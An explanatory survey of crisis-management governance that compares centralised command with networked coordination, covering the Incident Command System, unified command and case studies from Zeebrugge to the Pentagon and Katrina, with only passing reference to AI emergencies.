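# Centralised command and networked governance in crisis management, and what they imply for AI emergencies

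## What hierarchy and network mean in crisis management

Crisis management means preparing for and responding to sudden, grave threats to a society, such as floods, epidemics, riots, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks. These events involve organisations that rarely work together otherwise, from fire brigades and hospitals to ministries, private firms and volunteer groups. Governments can put one commander over all of them, or leave each organisation independent and try to coordinate them as a network. Scholars of public administration, sociologists of disaster and military theorists have argued over these two approaches since at least the 1960s. The same choice arises in AI emergencies, which are crises caused or driven by the behaviour, failure or misuse of AI systems.

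In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. The masters of merchant ships and other vessels started a rescue on their own initiative. The master of the biggest vessel coordinated the work at sea, and the rescuers resisted the government's attempts to take over. Politicians and senior officials hurriedly set up a policy centre on land, but according to *Crisis Decision Making* ('t Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin, 1993), it could only monitor information, deal with the press and keep some hold on the mass of volunteers. Nobody commanded the whole operation. The case raises the question of whether this was a failure of the Belgian state that a stronger commander would have fixed, or a reasonable way to run such a rescue.

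### Crisis, hierarchy and network

Boin and 't Hart (2010), in *Organising for Effective Emergency Management*, speak of a crisis when people perceive a threat to the core values or life-sustaining functions of a social system, and someone must act urgently while much remains unknown. They use "crisis", "emergency" and "disaster" interchangeably. Because this definition depends on perception, officials can look at the same facts and disagree about whether they face a crisis. In the early days of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought it made little difference whether a Soviet missile came from Moscow or from Cuba. Had his view prevailed, the United States might have deliberately done nothing.

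Ordinary bureaucracy copes badly with all three features of a crisis. Its consultations take more time than an urgent problem allows, and its rules are designed for cases that officials have seen before.

In a hierarchy, every member except the one at the top answers to a superior. Network analysts use a stricter definition, which *The Dynamics of Cross-Sector Collaboration in Centralized Disaster Governance* (Ku, Han and Lee, 2021) applies to South Korea's response to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. In a pure hierarchy, orders run only downward, any two members below the top have a common superior, and no link is redundant, so *N* organisations need exactly *N* − 1 links. Ku, Han and Lee define a network as three or more members that work together towards a collective goal. Network governance is the set of rules, roles and relationships through which autonomous organisations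 coordinate, and it differs from hierarchy essentially because these organisations have no common superior.

In the first weeks of the MERS outbreak, 1,202 organisations took part in the response. A pure hierarchy would have connected them with 1,201 links, whereas direct contact between every pair would have required 721,801. Ku and colleagues, working from a ministry white paper and 6,187 newspaper articles, found about 2,700 links over the whole epidemic. That is certainly an undercount, since such sources over-represent the formal acts of central government, but in a response of this size every organisation is unlikely to deal directly with every other.

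Networks also differ in shape. Nowell and colleagues (2017), in *The Structure of Effective Governance of Disaster Response Networks*, describe four types: closed networks, where nearly all members are linked to one another; centralised networks, where members connect only through a hub; brokered networks, where go-betweens join separate subgroups; and core–periphery networks, with a dense centre and a sparsely connected edge. A network can be highly centralised without being a hierarchy, because the hub may relay every message and still have no power to give orders. In the United States, no body normally has the legal authority to compel cooperation from all the public agencies, companies, charities and citizens' groups that respond to a disaster spanning several jurisdictions.

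### Command, control and coordination

People use "command" and "control" loosely, and specialists use them in two incompatible ways. *Understanding Command and Control*, by Alberts and Hayes, gives a military account in which command establishes the intent of an operation, allocates roles and resources, and sets limits on action. Control means checking whether efforts are on track and adjusting them within those limits, for example by moving resources, but only command may change the intent.

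Emergency services in Australia and New Zealand instead distinguish command from control by organisation. In the 1998 Australian Emergency Management Glossary, which Charles Sturt University's *Purpose of the management structure* reproduces for students, command runs vertically within one organisation and control runs horizontally across several. The New Zealand Fire Service's *Incident Management* manual likewise gives the incident controller control of the response, while each agency keeps command of its own people. A controller can give the police the task of closing a road, but the police decide which constables go. This second usage is more helpful for responses that involve many agencies, because it separates the power to set an organisation a task from the power to run it.

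Coordination is weaker than command or control. The New South Wales *State Emergency and Rescue Management Act 1989* defines it as the "bringing together of agencies and individuals" for effective management, and expressly excludes control by direction. An official with coordination powers alone can only convene, inform and persuade. A minister who promises to "take command" of a disaster may therefore have no legal power to direct the agencies responding to it.

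### What can be centralised

Centralisation means moving decisions to fewer people or to a higher level of authority, but other things can be centralised too. Alberts and Vassiliou, writing on failures of military command, distinguish approaches to command by who holds the right to decide, who interacts with whom, and how far information spreads. In a civil crisis, it also matters who controls people and equipment and who speaks to the public.

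A crisis response can be centralised in some respects and not in others. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, seafarers made the rescue decisions while the government centre tracked information and handled the press. During the Dutch riots of the early 1980s, control over police resources was centralised on paper but dispersed in practice. The Netherlands then had 148 local police forces, mostly small or medium-sized, and one national force. A local force that needed reinforcements was supposed to send a request through the mayor to the provincial governor, who decided after consulting the Home Office. Police commanders found this unworkable, called for help through their own channels, and got formal permission afterwards.

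Ku and colleagues distinguish functional centralisation, in which one authority directs agencies that would otherwise work in parallel, from intergovernmental centralisation, in which national government takes control from local government. The Incident Command System, the standard US method for placing responders from many organisations under one temporary hierarchy, is centralised only in the functional sense, since the commander may well be a local fire chief. In China and Turkey, by contrast, central authorities tend to make the strategic and tactical decisions, and occasionally the operational ones too.

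In the Korean data, how centralised the response appears depends on the measure used. Ku and colleagues calculated how far outgoing links were concentrated on a few organisations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.26 in the early response to 0.57 at the height of the epidemic and 0.85 in its aftermath. This rise may not reflect steady centralisation, because the number of organisations fell from 1,202 to 194 over the same period, so the last score describes a much smaller group after the danger had passed. They also counted four kinds of link separately: communication, information sharing, resource sharing, and joint action or decision. In the early weeks, joint decisions tended to connect health bodies with other bodies, while communication and information sharing mostly stayed within each group.

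### The centralisation thesis

The best-known claim in this field is that authority moves upward in a crisis. Driskell and Salas, who tested the effects of stress on group decisions, call it one of the most frequently cited propositions in the literature on organisations. The political scientist Charles Hermann stated the classic version in 1963. It usually appears alongside a second claim, that authority *should* move upward, and the two are easy to confuse.

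'T Hart and colleagues found that researchers used "centralisation" to mean three different things. Researchers of international crises reported that a few chief executives and their closest advisers made the critical decisions informally and put off dissent until later. Disaster researchers reported that national governments took over from local ones, sometimes through a formal trigger such as a US president's disaster declaration. Others meant crisis government, in which the executive gains emergency powers and parliament holds back until the tension drops.

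There was evidence for each, but a good deal of it was circular, because some countries write the need for hierarchical coordination into the legal definition of a disaster, which makes the response to any "disaster" centralised by definition. The early cases were also skewed towards war and diplomacy, where presidents and monarchs make the decisions anyway, and where a researcher who studies the president's advisers will naturally find them deciding things. In a domestic emergency, nobody automatically looks to central government to act, and the legal lines of authority are much less clear.

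### The 1993 revision

't Hart and colleagues studied a wider range of crises, and field operations as well as cabinet rooms, and found seven other patterns.

Authority may move *down* informally, as it did in December 1975, when South Moluccan militants seized a train at Wijster and, during that siege, the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The ministerial crisis centre was overloaded, and the mayor of Amsterdam took a prominent role that the official plans did not give him. Governments can also delegate authority formally and in advance. Since Eisenhower, US presidents have authorised certain military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike disables Washington.

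Sometimes a crisis centre does not really govern and is little more than a meeting place. Agencies bargain and compete through the emergency, partly because their budgets and survival may depend on how they look afterwards. 'T Hart and colleagues call this bureau-politics. Rivalry between the US armed services, for example, damaged the planning of the mission to rescue American hostages in Iran.

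Leaders may also make no decision, deliberately or not. In 1985, crowd violence before a European football final at the Heizel stadium in Brussels left 39 people dead and 450 wounded. The Belgian interior minister stayed at his apartment and let officials at the stadium decide whether the match should go ahead, because he had concluded that they were better placed to judge. He promised to bear the responsibility himself. Press and parliament attacked him for indifference, which suggests that the public expects a leader to step in whether or not it would help.

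The police at the same stadium illustrate paralysis. For 25 minutes constables and junior officers watched the confrontation build. They had only vague instructions, they could not reach their section commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone higher. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that centralisation is at least the safe default.

The remaining two patterns are close to opposites. In situational dominance, events force people on the spot to act without consulting anyone. The results range from the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 to East German border guards opening the Berlin Wall in 1989 under pressure from the crowd. In strategic evasion, those at the top insist that the crisis is somebody else's responsibility. 'T Hart and colleagues count the Thatcher government's handling of the 1984–85 miners' strike as an example,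 on the grounds that it recast an industrial dispute as a problem of law and order.

They propose that the pattern depends on three conditions. The first is how little time people think they have. The second is whether one looks at the strategic level, where leaders set the main direction, or the operational level, where responders deal with the threat directly. The third is whether the organisation had a *mechanistic* structure before the crisis, relying on routine and formal chains of command, or a *pragmatic* one, relying on flexible project teams. Their eight hypotheses fit in a small table.

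| Time pressure | Structure before the crisis | Strategic level | Operational level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mechanistic | Attempts to centralise further | Paralysis |
| High | Pragmatic | Informal decentralisation or strategic evasion | Situational dominance |
| Low | Mechanistic | Centralisation and bureau-politics | Preset routines and bureau-politics |
| Low | Pragmatic | Formal decentralisation and bureau-politics | Varied local action and bureau-politics |

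The most important prediction, in the top row of the table, is that a rigid organisation under time pressure will centralise authority just as its people in the field freeze. The two effects plausibly reinforce each other. The table also implies that rivalry between agencies fades when they have minutes or hours and returns when they have weeks.

These are hypotheses, and 't Hart and colleagues picked cases to illustrate them rather than drawing a sample. The variables are also hard to apply consistently. 't Hart and colleagues describe NASA's routine flight control as strictly planned and centralised, yet they use the Apollo 13 emergency, in which ground controllers gradually gave up control to the astronauts, to show how well pragmatic organisations adapt. If the same organisation can count as either type, the theory will be hard to refute.

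Later evidence gives the third condition some support, provided that "structure" means working relationships and not constitutional form. *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, a comparison of Germany and Italy during COVID-19, found that the pandemic intensified the existing relationship between centre and regions, which was cooperative in Germany and quarrelsome in Italy. Constitutional form alone predicts much less. Toubeau (2026), in *The responses of multi-level states to the crisis of Covid-19*, points out that federal Switzerland centralised much as unitary France did. *The Public Health Response to COVID-19 in Vietnam* records that commune authorities made and carried out many of the measures there, even though Vietnam is a one-party state.

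### The two schools

Researchers still divide over what governments ought to do. Nowell and colleagues describe one camp that traces bad outcomes to inadequate command and another that traces them to too much of it. (The same botched response can serve as evidence for both, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.)

Supporters of centralised command argue that a crisis leaves no time for hundreds of organisations to negotiate over who gets the last ambulances. Someone has to rank the tasks, prevent duplicated effort and keep one agency's actions from undermining another's. A single authority also gives everyone one place to send information and get instructions. According to *“Intracrisis-learning” and “intercrisis-learning” in the German Local Administration*, many studies of public administration in crises favour centralisation on the grounds that it makes decisions faster and more coherent.

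The other camp answers that no one at the top can know or command enough to play this part. Boin and 't Hart list total reliance on command and control among the avoidable failures of governments. In fast-moving disasters on several fronts, they argue, responders lose time sending requests up the hierarchy and waiting for orders. The person with authority may also lack the relevant competence. Boin (2009), in *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management*, adds that it is often unclear who "owns" a modern crisis. Roberts, in *The temptation and danger of centralisation*, considers both centralised and federal rule seriously flawed, and warns that in a crisis people forget the lasting costs of centralised rule.

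Both camps appeal to speed, but they disagree about whether more time is lost in reaching agreement or in passing messages up and down the chain of command. There is probably no general answer, because agreement is the bottleneck when responders compete for the same scarce resource, while the chain of command is the bottleneck when the people in the field already know what to do. Hala Altamimi, writing for ICMA, an association of city managers, draws on a national survey of US city governments to argue that a balance between the two approaches serves managers better than either extreme. However, her subject is how cities carry out organisational change in hard times, and the lessons may not apply to emergencies such as wildfires.

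Disaster response in the US combines hierarchy and network. Nowell and colleagues observe that almost every response uses the Incident Command System, a hierarchy under one commander, inside a wider network that nobody has the legal power to command.

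## How the Incident Command System works

The hierarchy inside that network began as a firefighting reform. Over thirteen days in the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings. City, county, state and federal crews fought the fires together, but often with conflicting aims. According to *What Is ICS*, a short guide to the system, the agencies had different structures, incompatible communications and different words for the same things. They had no way to plan jointly, and it was often unclear who had authority over whom. Chang (2015), in *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, adds that resources were short and that nobody could decide which task should get them first.

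The Incident Command System (ICS) was one part of the scheme produced by FIRESCOPE, a joint design effort that the federal government paid for. In 1980 federal officials made it part of a national programme for all federal agencies with wildfire duties. Fire departments then adopted it for other emergencies, and a 1986 law required it for responses to hazardous materials. Beyond that, adoption was mostly voluntary. Organisers have since used it for hospital surges, epidemics and the 2010 Vancouver Olympics, according to *Application of Incident Command Structure to clinical trial management*, which proposes running medical trials the same way.

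The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the US government to make ICS, which firefighters already used, national policy. Bush (2003), in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, called for "a single, comprehensive national incident management system", and in 2004 the Department of Homeland Security published the National Incident Management System (NIMS). ICS is the core of NIMS, which also covers public information and the bodies that coordinate agencies away from the scene. State and local governments must adopt NIMS to receive federal preparedness grants.

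The third edition of NIMS dates from 2017. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* explains that a 2025 executive order put the 2003 directive on a list of policies for review. The order also pressed the states to take more responsibility for disasters. In 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* still told staff that law and the directive require the department to use NIMS.

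### Building the organisation

The first qualified responder to arrive, such as a fire captain or police sergeant, takes command and initially holds every other post as well. CCAHA (2020), a conservation centre in Philadelphia that advises museums and archives, gives the rule of thumb that a vacant role falls to the role above it. The organisation grows as the commander hands work over, and the commander's post is the last to close.

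The system divides the work into four sections. Leonard and Howitt (2010), in *Organizing Response to Extreme Emergencies*, describe the split largely in terms of time. The operations chief runs what is happening now, the planning chief prepares the next period, and the logistics chief finds the people and supplies both need. A finance section tracks resources and costs, and matters less to the response itself. Three other officers, for safety, public information and liaison with other agencies, report directly to the commander. Where several agencies have legal responsibility, their leaders may share the commander's role, an arrangement called unified command.

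Everyone in the structure reports to one supervisor. *NIMS Management*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives five subordinates per supervisor as the optimum and three to seven as the normal range. FEMA calls the ratio a guideline and says that effective management often requires a very different one. A commander who fills all four sections and all three staff posts has seven direct subordinates, the top of the normal range.

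The span of control (the number of people who report to one supervisor) determines the rest of the design. When a supervisor has too many subordinates, the system adds a layer of supervision. A *division* covers an area, such as the north side of a fire. A *group* does one job, such as search and rescue, wherever it is needed. A *branch* puts several divisions or groups under one director. FEMA's *Modular Organization* also tells supervisors with too few subordinates to merge units or stand them down. CCAHA notes that responders rarely fill every position in the organisation chart.

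### A fire that grows

Suppose that a crew is a captain and five firefighters, and that every supervisor directly supervises exactly five people. Real crews vary, and engines commonly carry fewer people. A grass fire starts beside a road and one crew responds. Its captain is the incident commander and also fills every other management role, including operations chief.

The wind rises and four more crews come. A chief arrives and takes over as commander, and the first captain goes back to leading one crew. When a sixth crew arrives, the commander can supervise six captains, which is within FEMA's range, or split the fire into an east and a west division with three crews each. After the split, the commander deals directly with only two people on the fire line and has some time to plan the next few hours. By evening the fire has reached a town, and the pyramid fills up as follows.

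| Firefighters | Crews | Supervisors | Layers of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 (the captain, as commander) | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 6 (5 captains, commander) | 2 |
| 125 | 25 | 31 (25 captains, 5 division supervisors, commander) | 3 |
| 625 | 125 | 156 (125 captains, 25 division supervisors, 5 branch directors, commander) | 4 |

In the last row, 781 people work on the fire, and one in five of them is a supervisor. An exercise in Firehouse's *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations* also reaches a maximum of 125 teams, assuming the commander deals with the five branch directors personally. In practice, the commander of a fire this large also needs people for planning, supplies, safety and the press, and cannot supervise all of them and five branch directors within a reasonable span of control. So the commander appoints an operations chief to take over the branches,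 which adds a fifth layer of supervisors. A firefighter's report that the fire has jumped a road now passes through a captain, a division supervisor, a branch director and the operations chief before it reaches the commander.

These figures depend heavily on the span. With a span of seven, three layers would cover 343 firefighters instead of 125. With a span of three, the 625 firefighters in the last row would need six layers. A narrow span gives each supervisor more time to listen but lengthens the path from the fire to the commander, so the guideline of five is a compromise.

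In practice, a response can grow much faster than this. In October 2003 fire agencies in southern California faced over 900 fires, about a dozen of which became major. Leonard and Howitt report that the response grew from nobody in the field to about 15,000 firefighters and other personnel in roughly a week. More than 20 people died and the fires destroyed over 3,000 homes. Leonard and Howitt still judge the response reasonably effective and say they have no better or more reliable approach to offer. Their judgement is fair, but without a comparison it does not show how much of the credit belongs to the command system and how much to the agencies' decades of practice together.

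### The planning cycle

In the first hours, the commander works from a short briefing and a few spoken orders. After that, the response runs in *operational periods*, commonly of 12 or 24 hours, each with its own incident action plan. Trainers draw the sequence as a letter P, where the stem is the initial response and the loop repeats until the incident ends.

The loop starts when the commander sets objectives for the next period, such as keeping the fire west of the river and reopening the hospital road by noon. The operations chief works out tactics to achieve them and lists the crews and equipment required. Logistics checks whether it can supply them, and the safety officer looks for hazards in the plan. The senior staff then meet to settle differences, the planning section writes up the result, and the commander approves it. At the start of the period, the operations chief briefs the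 supervisors. While they carry out the plan, the planning section collects progress reports, which the commander uses to set the next objectives.

The plan need not be written. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, from its course on NIMS, recommends an action plan for every incident but says a written one is increasingly important when the response will last more than one operational period, becomes more complex, or involves several agencies or jurisdictions. A written plan gives people who have never met a common set of assignments. It also fixes much of what they will do for half a day or more, based on what the planners knew the evening before. Supervisors can adjust tactics during the period, and will have to do so in a fast-moving incident.

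Command is transferred by a set procedure. The outgoing commander briefs the successor, face to face if possible, on the situation, objectives, resources and assignments. Both then make sure that everyone on the incident knows who is in charge and from what time. A higher-ranking officer does not become commander just by arriving. The procedure exists because a change of commander is a vulnerable moment. The sociologists Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes argued in 1990, after reviewing eight disasters, that information is lost in these transfers anyway.

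### How a bureaucracy can be flexible

In 2001, the organisation scholars Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined why one fire department that used ICS did not freeze under time pressure. 't Hart and colleagues expected rigid organisations to freeze, and ICS looks rigid, with its job titles, forms and chain of command. Bigley and Roberts attributed the department's result partly to four ways of changing the structure while it is in use.

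The first is *structure elaborating*. Officers build the organisation piece by piece to fit what they find at the scene, as in the growing fire above, rather than filling a complete chart. In *role switching*, people drop one job and take up another as needs change, as the first captain did when the chief arrived. This works because the system defines each role separately from the person who holds it.

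*Authority migrating* is more surprising in a hierarchy, because decisions on a particular problem pass informally to whoever knows most about it, although the organisation chart stays the same. If a warehouse fire turns out to involve pesticides, a junior officer with chemical training may in effect decide where crews can go, while the commander keeps formal responsibility. *System resetting* means that the commander abandons a failing approach, pulls people back and starts again with a different organisation. When a roof is about to collapse, for example, crews fighting the fire from inside withdraw, and the commander regroups them to protect the neighbouring buildings.

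Bigley and Roberts also found that the department let its people improvise within limits. Firefighters could use a tool for a purpose it was not made for, adapt a routine, and sometimes depart from a rule, as long as this still served the objectives and did not endanger other crews. To meet those conditions, everyone needed a roughly accurate picture of what the others were doing, so officers put much of their effort into building this picture, passing it on and combining it with the pictures of those above and below them.

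This remains the best account of how the hierarchy can adapt, but it is based on the daily work of one department, whose members had trained together and trusted one another's competence. Authority can pass down to a junior officer much more easily when the chief knows what that officer can do than when the responders are strangers from a dozen agencies.

Chang reached a compatible result by coding two official ICS documents and three online courses. He found both "mechanistic" features, such as fixed rules and ranks, and "organic" ones, such as consultation and discretion. He also identified nine points at which the people running a response make it more mechanistic or more organic. He then interviewed 28 people about how they make these choices, which include whether to have one commander or several, how wide to set the span of control, and whom to pick as a new leader. The official texts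 alone therefore do not determine how centralised a response will be. Chang found many of his interviewees through one another, and he warns that, as a former fire officer, he may favour the mechanistic side. Moynihan (2008), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, likewise treats the system as a hierarchy whose workings depend on the network around it.

### Where it works and where it does not

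Leonard and Howitt studied Black Saturday, the bushfires that killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria on 7 February 2009, using testimony to the royal commission that investigated them. They distinguish routine emergencies from extreme ones. A routine emergency can be large and dangerous, but responders have met its kind before and have a solution ready, which a hierarchy can carry out efficiently. An extreme emergency is a new kind of event, far exceeds what people prepared for, or combines several threats at once. Responders then have to improvise, and conditions may differ greatly from place to place.

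Leonard and Howitt argue that decisions belong at the centre when expertise is scarce and hard to teach, and reports and instructions travel quickly and accurately. Decisions belong in the field when many people can learn to make good judgements on the spot, and the centre would struggle to collect and answer all their reports. They believe extreme events usually fit the second case. They would leave the centre to set goals and priorities, settle conflicts between units and share out scarce resources.

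They still recommend ICS. They argue that local units can make the decisions within it, and that its main benefit comes from all agencies using the same system. The details of the sections matter much less. This defends ICS more as a common language than as a chain of command, and it implies that another standard would work about as well if it were as widespread and well practised. They concede that little systematic research shows decentralised coordination to be superior in extreme events, and rely on case studies that suggest it is.

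*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examines the use of ICS in nine disasters to which FEMA had sent its urban search and rescue task forces, which look for survivors in collapsed buildings. It finds that the system worked best when its users formed a community, the demands were routine to them, and there was little *emergence*, meaning that few new groups and new ways of doing things arose during the disaster itself. The paper calls ICS a partial solution that can impose order on some parts of a chaotic setting, and concludes that the effort to make it the comprehensive principle of American disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

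A wildfire in California tends to meet all three conditions. The agencies have agreements to lend each other crews, they fight fires together every year, and few bystanders join in. An earthquake in a big city may meet none of them. Because the conditions are often present or absent together, it is hard to tell from nine cases which matters most. If it is familiarity among the responders, governments can improve the response with joint exercises. But exercises cannot make a novel event routine, so if novelty is the main obstacle, governments need a different remedy.

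Some organisations have altered the roles to suit their own kind of emergency. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, published by the IBM Center for the Business of Government, describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did so for the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when much depended on what its scientists could establish about the disease. An AI emergency would probably resemble that pandemic more than it would a forest fire.

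ICS is widely used, but there is little evidence on whether it improves outcomes. Jensen and Waugh (2014), in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that responders consistently use the system as designed, or that it solves the common problems of disaster response. A second review, by Jensen and Thompson (2016), also found the research base thin. *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System*, a systematic review of the hospital version, selected 52 of 992 documents and identified 70 strengths and 15 weaknesses of the system. These counts summarise what people have written about the system and don't measure whether patients fared better. Newer studies are often small. *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command* (2026) rests on a single table-top exercise at one university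 hospital.

A better test would be difficult because researchers cannot randomly assign hurricanes to different command systems. Nearly every American agency has also used the same system, at least nominally, since 2004, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### The practitioners' reply

Practitioners tend to think better of ICS than academics do. For *The Incident Command System* (2000), Cole, an assistant chief in California's state fire service, collected the views of senior users there after 25 years of experience with the system. They credited the ready-made hierarchy, common terms, modular structure, action plan and span of control with much of the improvement in coordination. Cole's respondents knew the system as well as anyone, but they also had a stake in it, because their own state and service had invented it.

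An article in DomPrep, a trade publication on emergency preparedness, answers the critics more directly. It argues that they assume without proof that different kinds of incident need different management systems. A terrorist attack and a wildfire both require someone to set objectives, assign people and find supplies. This is a fair point, since the four sections contain nothing specific to fire. But Buck and colleagues' doubts are more about relations among the responders than the type of hazard, and a common list of functions does not make strangers into a community. The system's supporters also lack proof. FEMA's *ICS* says that the system has been "tested for more than 40 years", but it describes use of the system rather than tests of it.

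Many practitioners blame the failures on bad implementation. Wilson (2013), in *Lessons learned the hard way*, reports that a little over five million people had taken FEMA's basic online course by April 2013, and that critics and supporters alike worry about how agencies put the system into practice. Riecker (2026), an emergency management consultant, complains in *Attendance is not Readiness* that people talk about ICS as if it were the only thing a successful response needed, when it is people who solve the problems. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) makes the related argument that the original FIRESCOPE design was richer, and that later revisions simplified it until important management functions withered.

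This argument has some merit, because few people learn to command a disaster from an introductory online course. But it also lets defenders of the system blame every failure on misuse and credit every success to the design. If responders seldom use ICS as designed, as Jensen and Waugh found, neither defenders nor critics can infer much about the design from its failures and successes. A government choosing a system needs to know how it performs with the amount of training that agencies actually provide.

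*The Missing Piece of NIMS* (2012) argues that the reforms after 2001 produced checklists and common terms but did not teach commanders how to act in the chaotic first phase of a large incident, before there is any order to manage. Better training in the existing procedures would not close this gap. The planning cycle starts from objectives, and in that phase the commander may not yet know enough to set any.

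## Unified command and the dispute over who is in charge

The procedures described so far assume that everyone at the scene accepts one commander. But suppose an oil tanker hits a pier and spills oil into the harbour. The Coast Guard controls the water, a state department protects the environment, the city runs the fire and police services, and the ship's owner is responsible for the oil. None of them is in charge of the others. Unified command lets them fill the commander's role jointly. According to FEMA's training page *Unified Command*, agencies typically use it when no single body has the authority or the resources to manage the incident alone.

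### Sharing the commander's role

FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) gives three criteria for joining a unified command. A body should have legal authority or responsibility for some function, it should have the specific job of managing a major part of the response, and the incident should significantly affect its area of responsibility. A private company can qualify if it is the "responsible party", as the tanker's owner would be. The U.S. Fire Administration's course manual, *Introduction to Unified Command for All-Hazard Incidents*, has a blunter test. Members should be able to say that they have legal authority to be there, that they brought resources and funding, and that they can tolerate being named in a lawsuit. The Red Cross may shelter thousands of people and still not qualify, in which case it would normally deal with the command through the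 liaison officer.

The members of a unified command meet before their first operational period. Each explains its priorities and what the law or its own policy forbids it to do. They agree on one set of objectives, an overall strategy, a system for ordering supplies and a way to share costs. They also choose a single operations chief, normally from the agency most involved, who has full authority to carry out the operational part of the plan. The other agencies may supply deputies.

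*Unity of command* is the usual ICS rule that each person has one supervisor. *Unity of effort* means that organisations work towards common objectives even if they have no common superior. Unified command keeps unity of command below the operations chief, but its members at the top have only unity of effort.

No member of a unified command is the incident commander, and each keeps authority over their own people. The members can choose a spokesperson and may change that choice as the work changes, for example from a fire officer during the rescue to a police officer once the investigation begins. The spokesperson cannot decide alone, so members who disagree have to bargain or turn to their own superiors. This is probably why FEMA advises that the structure may work better with a limited number of members.

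### Tools for larger responses

Several other arrangements connect commands to each other or to the officials above them. They differ mainly in whether they have any power to command.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they decide | Power to command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified command | Officials from the agencies with legal responsibility | Objectives and plan for one incident | Yes, jointly |
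| Area command | One commander, or several jointly, above separate incident commanders | Priorities among incidents, and which of them gets scarce resources | Yes, over the incident commanders |
| Joint delegation of authority | Heads of several agencies, who authorise the same commander or team | The limits and priorities of the task | They pass it to the commander |
| Multiagency coordination group | Senior executives or their deputies | Gaps in policy, and the allocation of scarce resources | No |

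Suppose three fires are burning in one region and there are helicopters for only two. An area commander can rank the fires and send the helicopters accordingly. A coordination group can reach the same decision without commanding the response to any of the fires, because its members are the executives whose agencies own or pay for the equipment. The group has little to do when resources are plentiful and existing policy covers the case.

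### Moynihan's six crises

Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) compares six crises: wildfires in California in 1993 and 2003, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001, an outbreak of poultry disease in 2002–03, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Moynihan coded 61,995 units of text from documents on these cases. The reading is careful, but it covers only six cases, and some of the reports came from agencies assessing their own work.

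The article proposes that coordination gets harder as the network of responders becomes more diverse, that members contest the authority they are supposed to share, and that trust has to supplement formal control, even inside a hierarchy. *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007), an earlier report, gives much of the detail behind these propositions.

Diversity among responders posed the least difficulty in the wildfires, since most were firefighters who knew the system, but the fires still moved too fast for central command. At one point the Laguna fire of 1993 was burning 100 acres a minute, and although two fire departments had formed a unified command, in practice authority moved down to the crews. In the 2003 fires, plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours, half the length of a short operational period. During that year's Cedar fire, additional commands formed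 because the central one could not keep pace. Firefighters there distinguished "independent action", which served the leader's intent when no working command existed, from "freelancing", which meant ignoring a working command. Incident commanders accepted that independent action was sometimes unavoidable, but worried that crews who had acted alone would be reluctant to rejoin a command that had failed them.

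Moynihan found that the poultry outbreak lasted long enough for responders who began in disarray to learn, build capacity and sort out their coordination problems, whereas those fighting the fires did not have time to do so.

In Oklahoma City, a truck bomb destroyed about a third of a federal building and killed 168 people. The fire chief, Gary Marrs, met soon afterwards with the police chief, the mayor and the senior FBI agent, Bob Ricks, and they agreed that Marrs would be the incident commander. The federal government had a legal case for taking control because the attack was on federal property, and FEMA initially wanted to do so. The attorney general, Janet Reno, ordered it to assist instead. The FBI ran the crime scene, in effect as a second command, but accepted that rescue came first, and Marrs promised that his crews would be careful with the evidence. Ricks had seen relations between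 federal agents and local police break down during the siege at Waco two years earlier and was determined to avoid a repeat.

Oklahoma's emergency management department overstated the case when it called the response "ultimate proof that the Incident Command System works". The disaster area was small, local hospitals could cope with the injured, and the city's responders had practised together the year before. The willingness of federal officials to stand back also contributed at least as much to the result as the command system did.

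### The Pentagon and the two fire departments

Federal officials also stood back at the Pentagon, where James Schwartz, an assistant chief from the Arlington County Fire Department, took command within minutes. His chief arrived shortly afterwards and left him in command, reasoning that Schwartz had more recent experience of running incidents. Schwartz believed that FEMA and perhaps other federal agencies would have taken over if there had been any gap in command.

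Schwartz ran the response alone for more than eight hours. He waited until a meeting at six in the evening to explain to the main organisations how they would move to a unified command. The U.S. Fire Administration teaches that unified command should begin as soon as two agencies arrive, but Schwartz thought events were moving too fast for joint decisions, and nothing in the outcome suggests he was wrong. He also gave senior posts to officers from other departments and brought FEMA into the command, partly so that he would always know where its people were.

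Moynihan's most instructive comparison comes from the same site. Fire crews from neighbouring parts of Virginia joined Schwartz's command, but the fire department of Washington, DC, just across the river, set up its own. Its members had also trained in ICS, which governments around Washington had adopted as their regional model shortly before the attack, so ignorance of the rules cannot easily explain the difference. Working relationships are a more plausible explanation, and this comparison is the main evidence for Moynihan's third proposition. It is only one comparison, between departments that also differed in other ways, but it is evidence against the idea that shared training is enough to make people accept a commander from another organisation.

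### Three federal commands after Katrina

Hurricane Katrina was the first major disaster under the national system adopted in 2004. It affected 92,000 square miles, killed over 1,500 people and drew in more than 500 organisations. It also knocked out the communications that any command would have relied on. No single person took charge in the early stages, and Moynihan identifies at least three operational commands in the field.

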